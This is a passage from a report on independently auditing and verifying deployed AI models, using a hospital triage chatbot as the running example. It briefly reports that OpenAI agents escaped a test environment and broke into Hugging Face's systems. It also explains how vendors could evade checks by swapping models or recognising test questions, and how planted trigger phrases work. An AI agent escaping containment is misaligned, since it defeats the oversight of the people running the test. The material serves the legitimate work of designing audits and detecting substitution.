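| AAL-3, high | Years, with all weights and training data, and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, given heavy investment |
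| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with inspections of hardware and several independent teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, given heavy investment |

In late 2026, a buyer can reasonably expect AAL-1 from a cooperative frontier developer. AAL-2 depends on companies giving outsiders much more access than they usually do. Goyal and colleagues describe how little access outsiders got after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report.

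The levels would need some adjustment for a small vendor. An AAL-1 audit normally reveals little about a company as a whole, but Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the audited system, which may be true of the hospital's vendor. The vendor's 40,000 training examples are also far less material than a frontier developer's. The scheme doesn't provide even part of the training data until AAL-2, but a laboratory could search all of these examples with software and have clinicians read a few thousand within the few weeks of an AAL-1 audit. Given how much the data helped Egler's agent, the hospital group should ask for it whatever level the rest of the audit reaches.

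### Vendors' objections and some replies

A vendor's training data may be the most valuable thing it owns, and an auditor that works for several companies might pass on what it learns, even by accident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) therefore recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and protecting training data and model weights. It also recommends that assessors prove they can protect confidential information before they receive any. According to the report, the access needed depends on the assessment, since an assessor repeating the developer's tests may need the model and a full account of the methods, while one designing new tests usually needs more time with the model.

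The principle is reasonable, but much depends on who decides what access is necessary, and the Forum's members have an interest in setting the minimum low. Evidence from experiments would be a better guide to what is necessary. An evaluator can check a claim about the rate of failure on chest pain without seeing any training data, so the vendor could fairly withhold the data from that check. But a vendor that did so could not fairly advertise that an independent laboratory had searched for hidden cues.

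Companies planning a merger let a separate team examine confidential papers in a "clean room", and Brundage and colleagues suggest the same for AI audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes giving only technical evaluators access to weights, in rooms with no outside network and no way to export data. General auditors would see only policies and similar records. Non-disclosure agreements with penalties can add protection.

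A confidentiality agreement should protect the vendor's secrets but leave the hospital's laboratory free to report its results, its methods and what access it had. For the PIN terminals, non-disclosure agreements kept the public from learning even which laboratory had done the evaluation.

Security is a separate worry, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model or study it for weaknesses. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis on the weights through a controlled connection that prevents copying. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site review but call it unfeasible for now, mainly because governments would resist foreign inspectors and no international body exists to send them. Those obstacles hardly apply to a laboratory visiting a vendor in its own country. For remote work, Tlaie and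 Farrell consider calculations on encrypted data far from ready for modern language models. They see more promise in secure hardware, though in early 2025 nobody knew whether it could handle the largest models. The hospital's vendor has less to lose than most, because its base model is already public and only the adapter is secret.

Data protection may be the hardest objection to answer in the hospital case. The vendor trained its model on real patients' messages, and those patients did not agree to let a laboratory read them. The vendor could remove identifying details first, but this might also remove the evidence. A privacy filter would typically delete a header that identifies a clinic, which is the cue the laboratory needs to find. On-site review would let a few people bound to confidentiality search the original messages without taking copies. The vendor would still need a lawful basis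 for giving them access, and could make that easier to establish by planning for audits when it first collects the data.

A vendor may also say that it has no right to show anyone the base model. In the hospital case, the laboratory can download the base itself and needs only the adapter from the vendor. A vendor that tunes a closed model through the developer's service cannot hand over the weights. Egler and colleagues worked under the same restriction, since all their models were OpenAI GPT models tuned through OpenAI's service, and the agent used only queries and the training data. Such a vendor can usually provide query access and the training data, as long as its agreement with the base developer allows outside testing.

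Audits take up staff time, which a company of 15 people may not have. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditors and using standard terms so that nobody has to negotiate each request. The staff time needed is a fair reason to limit an audit's length, and the hospital group could offer to pay for some of it.

If a vendor refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a company withholds its records. The laboratory could still use queries alone to certify the hospital model's failure rate on chest pain. But if the vendor would not show the training data even on its own premises, the laboratory should report that it could not support the claim about cues, however many tests the model had passed on cues the laboratory guessed.

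## Proving that the delivered model is the tested one

Even if the laboratory gets all the access it needs and the hospital's model passes, the group still has to know whether that model is the one answering its patients. It also has to know whether someone actually ran the stated test on the model and got the stated result, and whether the test was any good. Cryptography, secure hardware and statistics can help show that the model is the same and that the test took place, but they can't show that the test was any good.

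### Hashes and signatures for downloaded weights

A buyer who downloads a model can check whether the file is the one that was tested. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files give the same string. If the laboratory prints the tested file's hash in its report, the buyer can compute the delivered file's hash and compare the two.

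A hash doesn't show who published the file. Somebody who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys, a private one that the vendor keeps and a public one that anybody can use to check signatures. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a standard format for signing models. It works as follows:

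1. The vendor's software computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and configuration files.
2. It puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs the whole list with the private key.
3. The buyer's software recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest.
4. It then uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the key belongs to the company the buyer expected.

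For a fine-tuned model, the manifest should list both the base and the adapter.

A signature shows who vouches for a file, but the file may still have been badly made. Google (2023) recommends adding a signed record of how a model was produced, including everything that went into it. For the hospital's model, this record could list the hashes of the base model, the 40,000 training examples and the training program. Maruseac and colleagues' signing format did not yet include such details when they introduced it, but they planned to add training data sources and other information.

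A vendor can also sign a false record. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) leaves buyers to decide whose claims to trust, and to trust an author less if they catch it lying. This works better for a large developer with thousands of users checking its records than for a vendor with ten customers.

The hospital group never receives a file, so signatures don't solve its problem. Its vendor could publish a valid signature for the evaluated adapter and run a different adapter.

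### Identifying a hosted model from its replies

Some sellers seem to swap models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They ran an identity test on 24 models at three of these services, and 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Most of these sellers were anonymous individuals, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an established medical vendor would swap models.

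The obvious ways to catch a vendor swapping the tested model for another don't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that a one-line instruction could often make a model claim to be a different one. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling each of four models from its compressed version. Compression also barely changed exam scores, with one large Llama model scoring 78.2% before and 77.8% after. Checking for identical replies can wrongly flag an honest vendor. Even with randomness turned off, copies of the same model on different services gave different replies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

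Statistical tests rely on the pattern across many replies. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the tester gets one reply from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model. The tester scores every reply by how well the trusted copy predicts its words, then finds where the service's reply ranks among the others. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly. If the ranks bunch together, the models probably differ.

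This test detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 500 examples, which is encouraging for a buyer worried about a new adapter. It was much worse at detecting compression. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a compressed model from none to all, and averaged the detection rates. The average was 39% to 64% for compression to 4 bits per weight, but only 5% to 13% for compression to 8 bits. The test raises false alarms about 5% of the time, so it was nearly useless for detecting 8-bit compression.

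A vendor can also make a swap harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some messages. Cai and colleagues found that an earlier statistical test did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied 20% of replies. Differences between honest services make detection even harder. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examined 26 apparently honest services that offered two open-weight models with different settings. With thresholds that allowed for those settings, two older tests, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, never detected a 10% substitution using 200 requests.

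The company's own test checks for individual replies that remain surprising after adjusting for the service's general settings. With 200 requests, it detected substitution of 10% of replies at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for every service. But in one case, where the substitute was an older version of the same model, the test never detected substitution of 10% of replies, and it detected substitution of 25% only 7% of the time.

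### A cheap weekly test

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cheapest of the recent tests, in which a model answers trivial questions by choosing from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they tend to choose. The experimenters ask each of five questions 50 times and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers to each question from a trusted service.

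In a closer study of four models, this test was correct more than 99.5% of the time when the service used either the advertised model or one of 15 others. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and collecting the stored answers cost less than a dollar.

Since no outside copy of the vendor's fine-tuned model exists, the hospital group would need its laboratory to record the model's answers on the day of the evaluation. The group could then compare the service's later answers with these. Even at 5 cents a week, the requests would cost less than $3 a year, though lengthy standing instructions would raise the price. If the vendor's filters blocked questions about colours, the laboratory could write multiple-choice questions that sound like patients' messages.

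Miao and colleagues also changed the instructions and settings while keeping the model the same. The test often raised an alarm, but an alarm does not show whether the cause is a new model, prompt or tool. This is a nuisance for someone checking only the model's identity, but it is partly useful to the hospital group, since a prompt edit also calls the vendor's claims into question. Some large changes to the settings or instructions never raised an alarm, so a week without alarms does not prove that the vendor changed nothing.

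A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year. The group could repeat the test after each alarm and call the vendor only if the second test also raised one. If the two tests were independent, the group would call the vendor over a false alarm about once every eight years.

A dishonest vendor could still recognise the test questions and send only those to the evaluated model. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests the identity of models that use tools, found that a substitute trained to imitate the real model on known questions failed on new ones. The laboratory should therefore keep a large secret supply of questions, and the group should send them at different times of day through ordinary patient accounts.

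The group can run a more sensitive test if the vendor lets it see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind that detected a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. It needs only one token (a word or part of a word) of output per request, and the paper reports that it costs a thousandth as much as existing methods. However, many services hide these probabilities, and a finished application for patients would have no reason to show them except to allow this test.

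### An audit inside sealed hardware

Statistical tests can only indicate whether a swap is likely. Attestation can give firmer evidence, but it needs the vendor's cooperation. It relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. The chip also holds a secret key that nobody can extract, which it uses to sign a statement of which software the enclave has loaded.

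Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses an enclave to test a model without the vendor or the auditor seeing the other's secrets. In the hospital case, an audit would go like this:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement linking that key to that software.
2. The vendor and the laboratory each check the statement. The vendor then encrypts its model with the key and sends it in, and the laboratory does the same with its test messages and scoring program.
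3. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes, and runs the test.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. To answer patients, the vendor loads the model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ.
6. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the patient's message, the model and the audit result.

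The hospital group's software can check these signatures automatically, and the laboratory's messages stay secret from the vendor. But the laboratory wants clinicians to judge replies about chest pain, and clinicians cannot work inside an enclave. The enclave could instead sign the 3,000 replies and release them for the clinicians to score. The group could then verify where the replies came from, but it would have to trust the clinicians' scoring.

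Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights in an Amazon enclave that had no graphics chip. The model produced 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. If each reply has 200 tokens, generating 3,000 test replies would cost about $35, a trivial amount compared with the clinicians' fees. Answering 100,000 patients a month would cost about $1,160 instead of $24, and each patient would wait nearly two minutes.

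Newer graphics chips have their own secure mode, which removes most of this penalty. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on an Nvidia H100 with the secure mode on and off. The secure mode reduced output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. If the hospital's vendor can fit its model on one such chip, the added running cost should therefore be small. The main expense would probably be the engineering work to move the service into the enclave.

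Buyers who rely on an enclave have to trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by observing side effects of a computation or interfering with memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that a buyer can choose which maker to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but gives thieves more places to steal the model from.

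### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It lets someone prove mathematically that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. The vendor first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. The laboratory then sends its test messages. For each one, the vendor returns a reply and a proof that the committed weights produced it.

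The vendor must commit to its weights before it receives the test messages. Unlike in an enclave, the vendor can see these messages, so it could otherwise train the model to pass. The laboratory also needs new messages for every evaluation. If a program scores the replies, a proof can in principle cover the score too.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how the vendor can prove each layer separately, with hashes linking the proofs so that each layer's output has to be the next layer's input. The person checking sees the reply, the commitment and the proofs, but the weights and the incoming message can stay secret. A regulator could therefore check how the hospital's model answered a real patient without reading what the patient wrote.

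The obstacle is computing time. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. That estimate is for proving each token separately. But a model can process a finished message and reply in a single pass that gives its scores for every token, so one proof could cover the whole exchange if the service picks each token by a fixed rule.

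Proving a single pass through a model has become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system called zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove a pass through a Llama model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about training, took 131 seconds to prove a 512-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights, excluding any operations the system does not cover.

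At 131 seconds per proof, one machine would take four and a half days to prove 3,000 test replies, which is practical for an occasional evaluation. Proving all 100,000 monthly replies would keep about five machines running constantly. The group could instead ask for proofs of a random sample after the vendor has sent the replies. If the vendor used another model for 1% of replies, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those.

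*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method, whose proofs take milliseconds to check. The proofs reveal the values and weights along a path through the network, so the vendor gives up some secrecy.

### Checking whether a provider trained on the customer's data

A customer that pays for fine-tuning on its own data also worries that the provider might skip the work and return the base model. Zhang, Pal and colleagues show in *vTune* how to catch this by planting secret examples in the data.

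The customer copies a few examples, adds a trigger phrase to the end of each input, and puts an unlikely phrase, the signature, at the start of each answer. After training, it sends the model some inputs with the trigger. A model trained on the data should begin its answers with the signature, and any other model almost certainly won't. If a guess at the signature has probability *p* of being right, and the customer plants *N* examples and requires *k* of them to work, the chance of passing by guessing is

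P(pass) = 1 − F(*k* − 1; *N*, *p*)

where F is the binomial distribution's probability of *k* − 1 successes or fewer.

The experimenters tried this on seven datasets, including one of medical exam questions, and planted signatures in about 0.5% of the examples in most of them. The chance of passing by guessing was below 1 in 10³³ in every case. The method also worked on two OpenAI models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and it had little effect on how well the models performed their tasks. GPT-4o, asked to look for planted phrases in the combined data, found them only when they made up a tenth of a set of 100 examples.

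Those tiny probabilities rule out guessing, but they don't show that the provider used all the data. In the main experiments, a model passed if at least a tenth of the planted examples worked. A provider that trained on a random 9% of a dataset with 50 planted examples would pass about half the time, if the model learned every planted example it saw. Requiring half the planted examples to work would raise the share of the data needed to about 51%. But a stricter rule might fail honest providers, because one model learned only 36% of the planted examples in a set of Japanese news summaries.

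The hospital's laboratory could plant signatures in the 40,000 training examples before the vendor starts tuning. Finding them later in the model would show that the vendor had used at least some of that data. It would not be evidence that the vendor used only that data, because adding examples would not remove the signatures. It also would not identify the evaluated version, because any adapter trained on the same set would learn the same phrases. The laboratory would have to choose triggers that no patient would type.

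### What the hospital group would still miss

A sensible plan would start with the weekly statistical test, which needs nothing from the vendor after the evaluation. If the vendor already rents secure graphics chips, or can switch to them, the group should ask for attestation as well. How much attestation proves depends on what the vendor puts inside the enclave.

| Change | Weekly statistical test | Attestation of the weights only | Attestation of the whole service |
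|---|---|---|---|
| New adapter | Probably detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Cheaper model for one message in ten | May miss it | Detects it if every reply has a signature | Detects it if every reply has a signature |
| New 60-word limit in the system prompt | May miss it | Misses it | Detects it |
| New filter for messages about overdoses | Detects it only if a test question triggers the filter | Misses it | Detects it |
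| Outdated leaflet among the retrieved documents | Detects it only if a test question concerns the leaflet | Misses it | Detects it only if the enclave also hashes the documents |
| Wrong patient's record from the appointment system | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

If only the weights are inside the enclave, the vendor can add instructions to a message before it goes in or shorten the reply after it comes out, and the signature on the original reply would still be valid. To prevent this, the vendor would have to put its prompt, filters and routing rules in the enclave too, and the group's software would have to check that the patient sees the same reply that was signed.

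Tools are harder to cover because they connect the model to systems that change constantly. An enclave can prove which program requested a patient's record, but not that the database returned the correct record. The group runs some of those systems itself and would have to check them in the ordinary way.

### The risk of flattering a weak test

Strong proof of a model's identity can make a weak test look better than it is. Schnabl and colleagues tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. A vendor could run the same three tests, publish a signed result, and advertise "cryptographically verified safety" without anyone having tested how the model answers questions about chest pain. Buyers made a similar mistake with the IBM 4758, whose top hardware rating did not cover the flaw in its software.

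The objection is a good reason not to let vendors advertise the proof without the test, but a weaker reason to do without proof, because a thorough test of the wrong model doesn't help patients either. Proof can also help expose some weaknesses in testing. If the laboratory's messages are readable only inside an enclave that publishes every result, a vendor that submits 27 versions cannot hide the 26 that did worse. If a patient receives a dangerous reply, the signature shows that it came from the model that passed, so the vendor cannot blame another version.

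Spending on proof may also leave less money for testing. The weekly test costs too little for this to matter, but proving every reply with zero-knowledge methods could cost more than the evaluation itself. The hospital group should first pay for enough chest-pain messages and clinicians' time to support the claim it cares about, and only then for stronger evidence of which model passed.

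## What existing certificates, standards and laws cover

A vendor may show the hospital group a certificate it already holds, or point out that it complies with the law, instead of offering to pay for 3,000 chest-pain messages and a team of specialists. This could save the group a lot of money, but only if the certificate or law covers what the group needs to know.

The vendor might hold any of several certificates or reports. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. SOC 2 is an accountants' report on a company's controls over its information systems. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The AI Controls Matrix is a list of recommended measures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026)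 explains how auditors can check those measures. HITRUST, which certifies information security, also offers a certificate for the security of AI systems.

| Instrument | Examines the organisation or the model? | Tests behaviour? | Applies to a company that only fine-tunes? | When does it lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | No | Yes | Usually after three years, with yearly checks |
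| SOC 2 | Organisation | No | Yes | No fixed date, but it describes a past date or period |
| AIUC-1, alone or with SOC 2 | Both | Yes, mainly with hostile prompts | Yes, if its product is an agent | After 12 months, with tests at least every three |
| AI Controls Matrix | Mainly the organisation | No, auditors check that the vendor did | Yes, explicitly | The matrix calls for a new assessment at least yearly |
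| HITRUST AI security certificate | The system's security measures | No, beyond its defences against attack | Yes | After one or two years |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developer and model | Only for the most powerful models | Very rarely | No expiry date |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Both | Yes, but often by the provider itself | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | A substantial modification requires a new assessment |
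| Illinois audit law | Frontier developer | Not necessarily | No | Yearly |
| California audit laws | Auditors | No | Indirectly, through its auditor | Depends on the auditor's registration |
| Bills before the US Congress | Frontier models | Yes | Probably not | None is law |
| New York City hiring law | Hiring tool | Yes, for differences by sex and race | Yes, if employers use its tool | After one year |

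### Certificates for good management

To earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company sets a policy for AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and checks its own work. An outside body then looks for evidence that it does these things. The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard targets this management system rather than an agent's behaviour. The hospital's vendor could hold the certificate while its model missed one heart attack in ten, provided the vendor had assessed that risk and followed its own procedure for it.

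The certificate also outlasts many versions of the product. In the earlier example, the vendor made 16 changes a year that could affect replies, so it would make about 48 before a three-year certificate expired. The certificate still helps somewhat, because a vendor that records its changes and assigns someone to approve them is easier to audit.

SOC 2, an examination developed by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), considers controls for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Processing integrity means that a system handles data completely and accurately, for example that every patient's message reaches the model. It doesn't cover whether the reply is good medical advice. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over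 a period of months.

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed adding points on AI for accountants to consider, including model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the management of training data. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants could adopt them earlier. An accountant might then ask the hospital's vendor how it monitors its model. The answer would describe a control, so the hospital group would still need a separate test to learn how often the model fails.

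### The AI Controls Matrix

The matrix fits the hospital's vendor better than most standards do, because it defines model providers to include companies that develop or distribute fine-tuned models. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to get a list of every model the provider developed or modified during the audit period and check it against training logs for omissions. They then check that each model in a sample went through adversarial testing, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment before release. They also look for signed weights and a record of changes since the previous version.

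The auditors confirm that the vendor tested its model, but they don't have to repeat the tests. These steps set no minimum standard for the tests, though a good auditor might object if the vendor had used 50 tidy messages and one lenient judge. Auditors also collect any SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports the vendor has, so a buyer who sees three documents may be reading three accounts of the same procedures, none based on an independent test.

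The Cloud Security Alliance published a companion document for organisations that buy AI on the same day, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). It tells auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits. Customers should also run regular tests that include misuse of AI in their own setting, and have a process for reviewing changes such as a new model version. The hospital group would fall short of this guidance if it relied only on the vendor's assessment against the matrix.

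### Security certificates

HITRUST, which American hospitals may already know for its certificates on protecting health data, also offers an AI certificate. It covers 13 security threats, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Depending on the system, a company has to meet up to 44 requirements specific to AI. Application providers and platform providers can apply, so a vendor that only fine-tunes models could apply, but a hospital that only uses the vendor's service could not.

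The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on which of HITRUST's general security assessments accompanies it. HITRUST warns that certified companies still have to deal with other risks, including privacy and ethics. The hospital group could reasonably treat the certificate as support for the claim that outsiders cannot extract patients' records, but it has no bearing on whether the model recognises a heart attack.

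### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC launched its certificate in 2025 to cover risks specific to AI agents. According to Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability. It is the only one of these certificates that puts much weight on testing the product itself.

To get an AIUC-1 certificate, a vendor first agrees which agent it will cover. An accredited auditor then collects evidence, including production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, one of the audit firms. AIUC sends the agent thousands of adversarial prompts and decides whether to issue the certificate. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, estimates in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the process takes roughly four to ten weeks. That is far quicker than a typical Common Criteria evaluation. The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC must test the agent again at least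 every three months.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai calls the pairing a promising step, though Desai runs the firm that was AIUC's first accredited auditor. A buyer would get an accountant's report on the company together with a test of the agent, which is convenient but doesn't extend what either one covers.

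Quarterly testing is better than a yearly audit, but if the hospital's vendor makes 16 relevant changes a year, about four will fall between one test and the next. The group should treat the latest result as evidence about the version AIUC tested, and apply the rule for suspended claims to every later version.

A test with thousands of prompts may also include only a few on the subject that matters. Suppose AIUC sends 3,000 prompts and 60 of them concern medical emergencies. If the model passes all 60, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate for such prompts, which is 50 times the limit in the claim about chest pain. That bound also applies only to hostile prompts like those in the test, whereas the claim is about ordinary messages from worried patients.

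The vendor also has a lot of control over what AIUC tests. Zeltser points out that the framework does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. The vendor could therefore choose a narrow configuration, like the one that earned Windows NT its rating. In some of the areas that call for judgement, including safety, the vendor can satisfy a requirement with documents alone.

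AIUC also writes the framework, accredits the auditors and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Critics see conflicts of interest. AIUC's founders reply that the company would bear the losses if certified agents caused harm. Zeltser still considers the report useful evidence, and advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions it covers and to ask for the most recent quarterly results.

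### When fine-tuning makes a vendor a model provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as the hospital vendor's base model, and another for AI systems in high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

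Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If they cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

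Very few fine-tuning companies will come near that threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. If the base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, C is about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. The hospital's vendor has 40,000 examples. If each has 500 tokens and the vendor goes through them three times, it trains on 60 million tokens and uses about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly 80,000 times too little to make the vendor a provider of a new model.

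The Commission had a practical reason to set the threshold high, since most people who publish adapters could not produce the documents the Act requires of a large developer. But the amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, as Bakman and colleagues showed with only 1,000 examples. The threshold therefore separates large developers from small ones quite well but doesn't identify the fine-tuned models whose safety has changed.

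The base developer's duties may not help the hospital group much either. The Act requires developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but it exempts many free, open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. The base model the vendor downloaded could be exempt.

### The EU's rules for high-risk uses

A vendor that is not covered by the rules for general-purpose models can still be responsible for a high-risk system. The high-risk rules depend on what the system is for, so they apply regardless of how much computing the vendor used. The Act lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so the hospital's model might qualify if it sorts messages by urgency. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside approval.

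Neither set of duties applies yet. The rules for listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. These dates reflect the 2026 amendment and come from *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

Once the rules apply, providers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs, arrange for human oversight and give users adequate information. They will also have to test each system against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance. For instance, the vendor could set a maximum failure rate for chest pain and test the finished model against it, which is close to the kind of checkable claim the hospital group wants.

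The weakness is that the provider chooses the threshold and, for most of the listed uses, assesses its own compliance. A medical device would get more outside scrutiny, because an independent body normally helps approve devices above the lowest risk class. A provider that substantially modifies its system must reassess it, but this gives the vendor a reason to call a new adapter a minor change, as Boeing had with its engines.

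The hospital group might itself become a provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that companies take on a provider's obligations if they put their own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modify it, or repurpose another system for a high-risk use. If the group presented the vendor's model to patients as its own assistant, it could need the vendor's test evidence to meet its legal duties, which would give it a stronger reason to ask for that evidence before signing.

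Missing standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a system that meets a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard whose reference appears in the EU's official journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, which according to the European Parliament covers AI providers' quality management systems. It may help an auditor judge the vendor's procedures, but other standards will have to address the system's accuracy and robustness.

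The law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendment postponed this problem without fixing it. Because of the delay, a vendor's statement in late 2026 that it "complies with the AI Act" is not evidence that it has met the high-risk requirements.

### Britain's plan to start with the assessors

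In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government planned to begin with professional standards for the people who assess AI, with the aim of certifying or registering them later. It did not start by certifying AI products, mainly because the technical standards behind such certificates were still immature. The roadmap counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent assessors made up a relatively small part of this market.

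There is a good case for this order, because a product certificate needs a test that different laboratories can apply in the same way, and few such tests exist for AI. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* called it notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and found little agreement on which risks matter most. A government that certified products against weak tests would repeat the problem of fax machines that were certified but had no encryption.

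The drawback is that buyers have to wait. Judging by the missed European deadlines, standards could take years, and vendors will go on advertising models as safe in the meantime. A register of competent assessors would help the hospital group find a laboratory, especially if it recorded which assessors had clinical expertise, but it would not give the group a result for any particular model.

### American states and the bills in Congress

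Three US states passed laws on independent AI audits in 2026. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators, describes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

Illinois has gone furthest, requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and setting rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on new or modified frontier models before deploying them. A small vendor of a medical model is not a frontier developer, so these requirements don't apply to it. The law also doesn't address harms such as a wrong reply about chest pain, which may be serious for the patient but is not the kind of catastrophe it covers.

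California passed two laws that regulate auditors rather than models. One requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations. The other creates a register of auditors and, according to the Transparency Coalition, bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. This could affect the hospital group even though its vendor is small, because a laboratory that audited the model in California might have to register. Registration will not be a reliable sign of an auditor's quality until the state has settled the requirements for registering.

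Virginia has only ordered a study. A state commission will recommend how to license independent auditors, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

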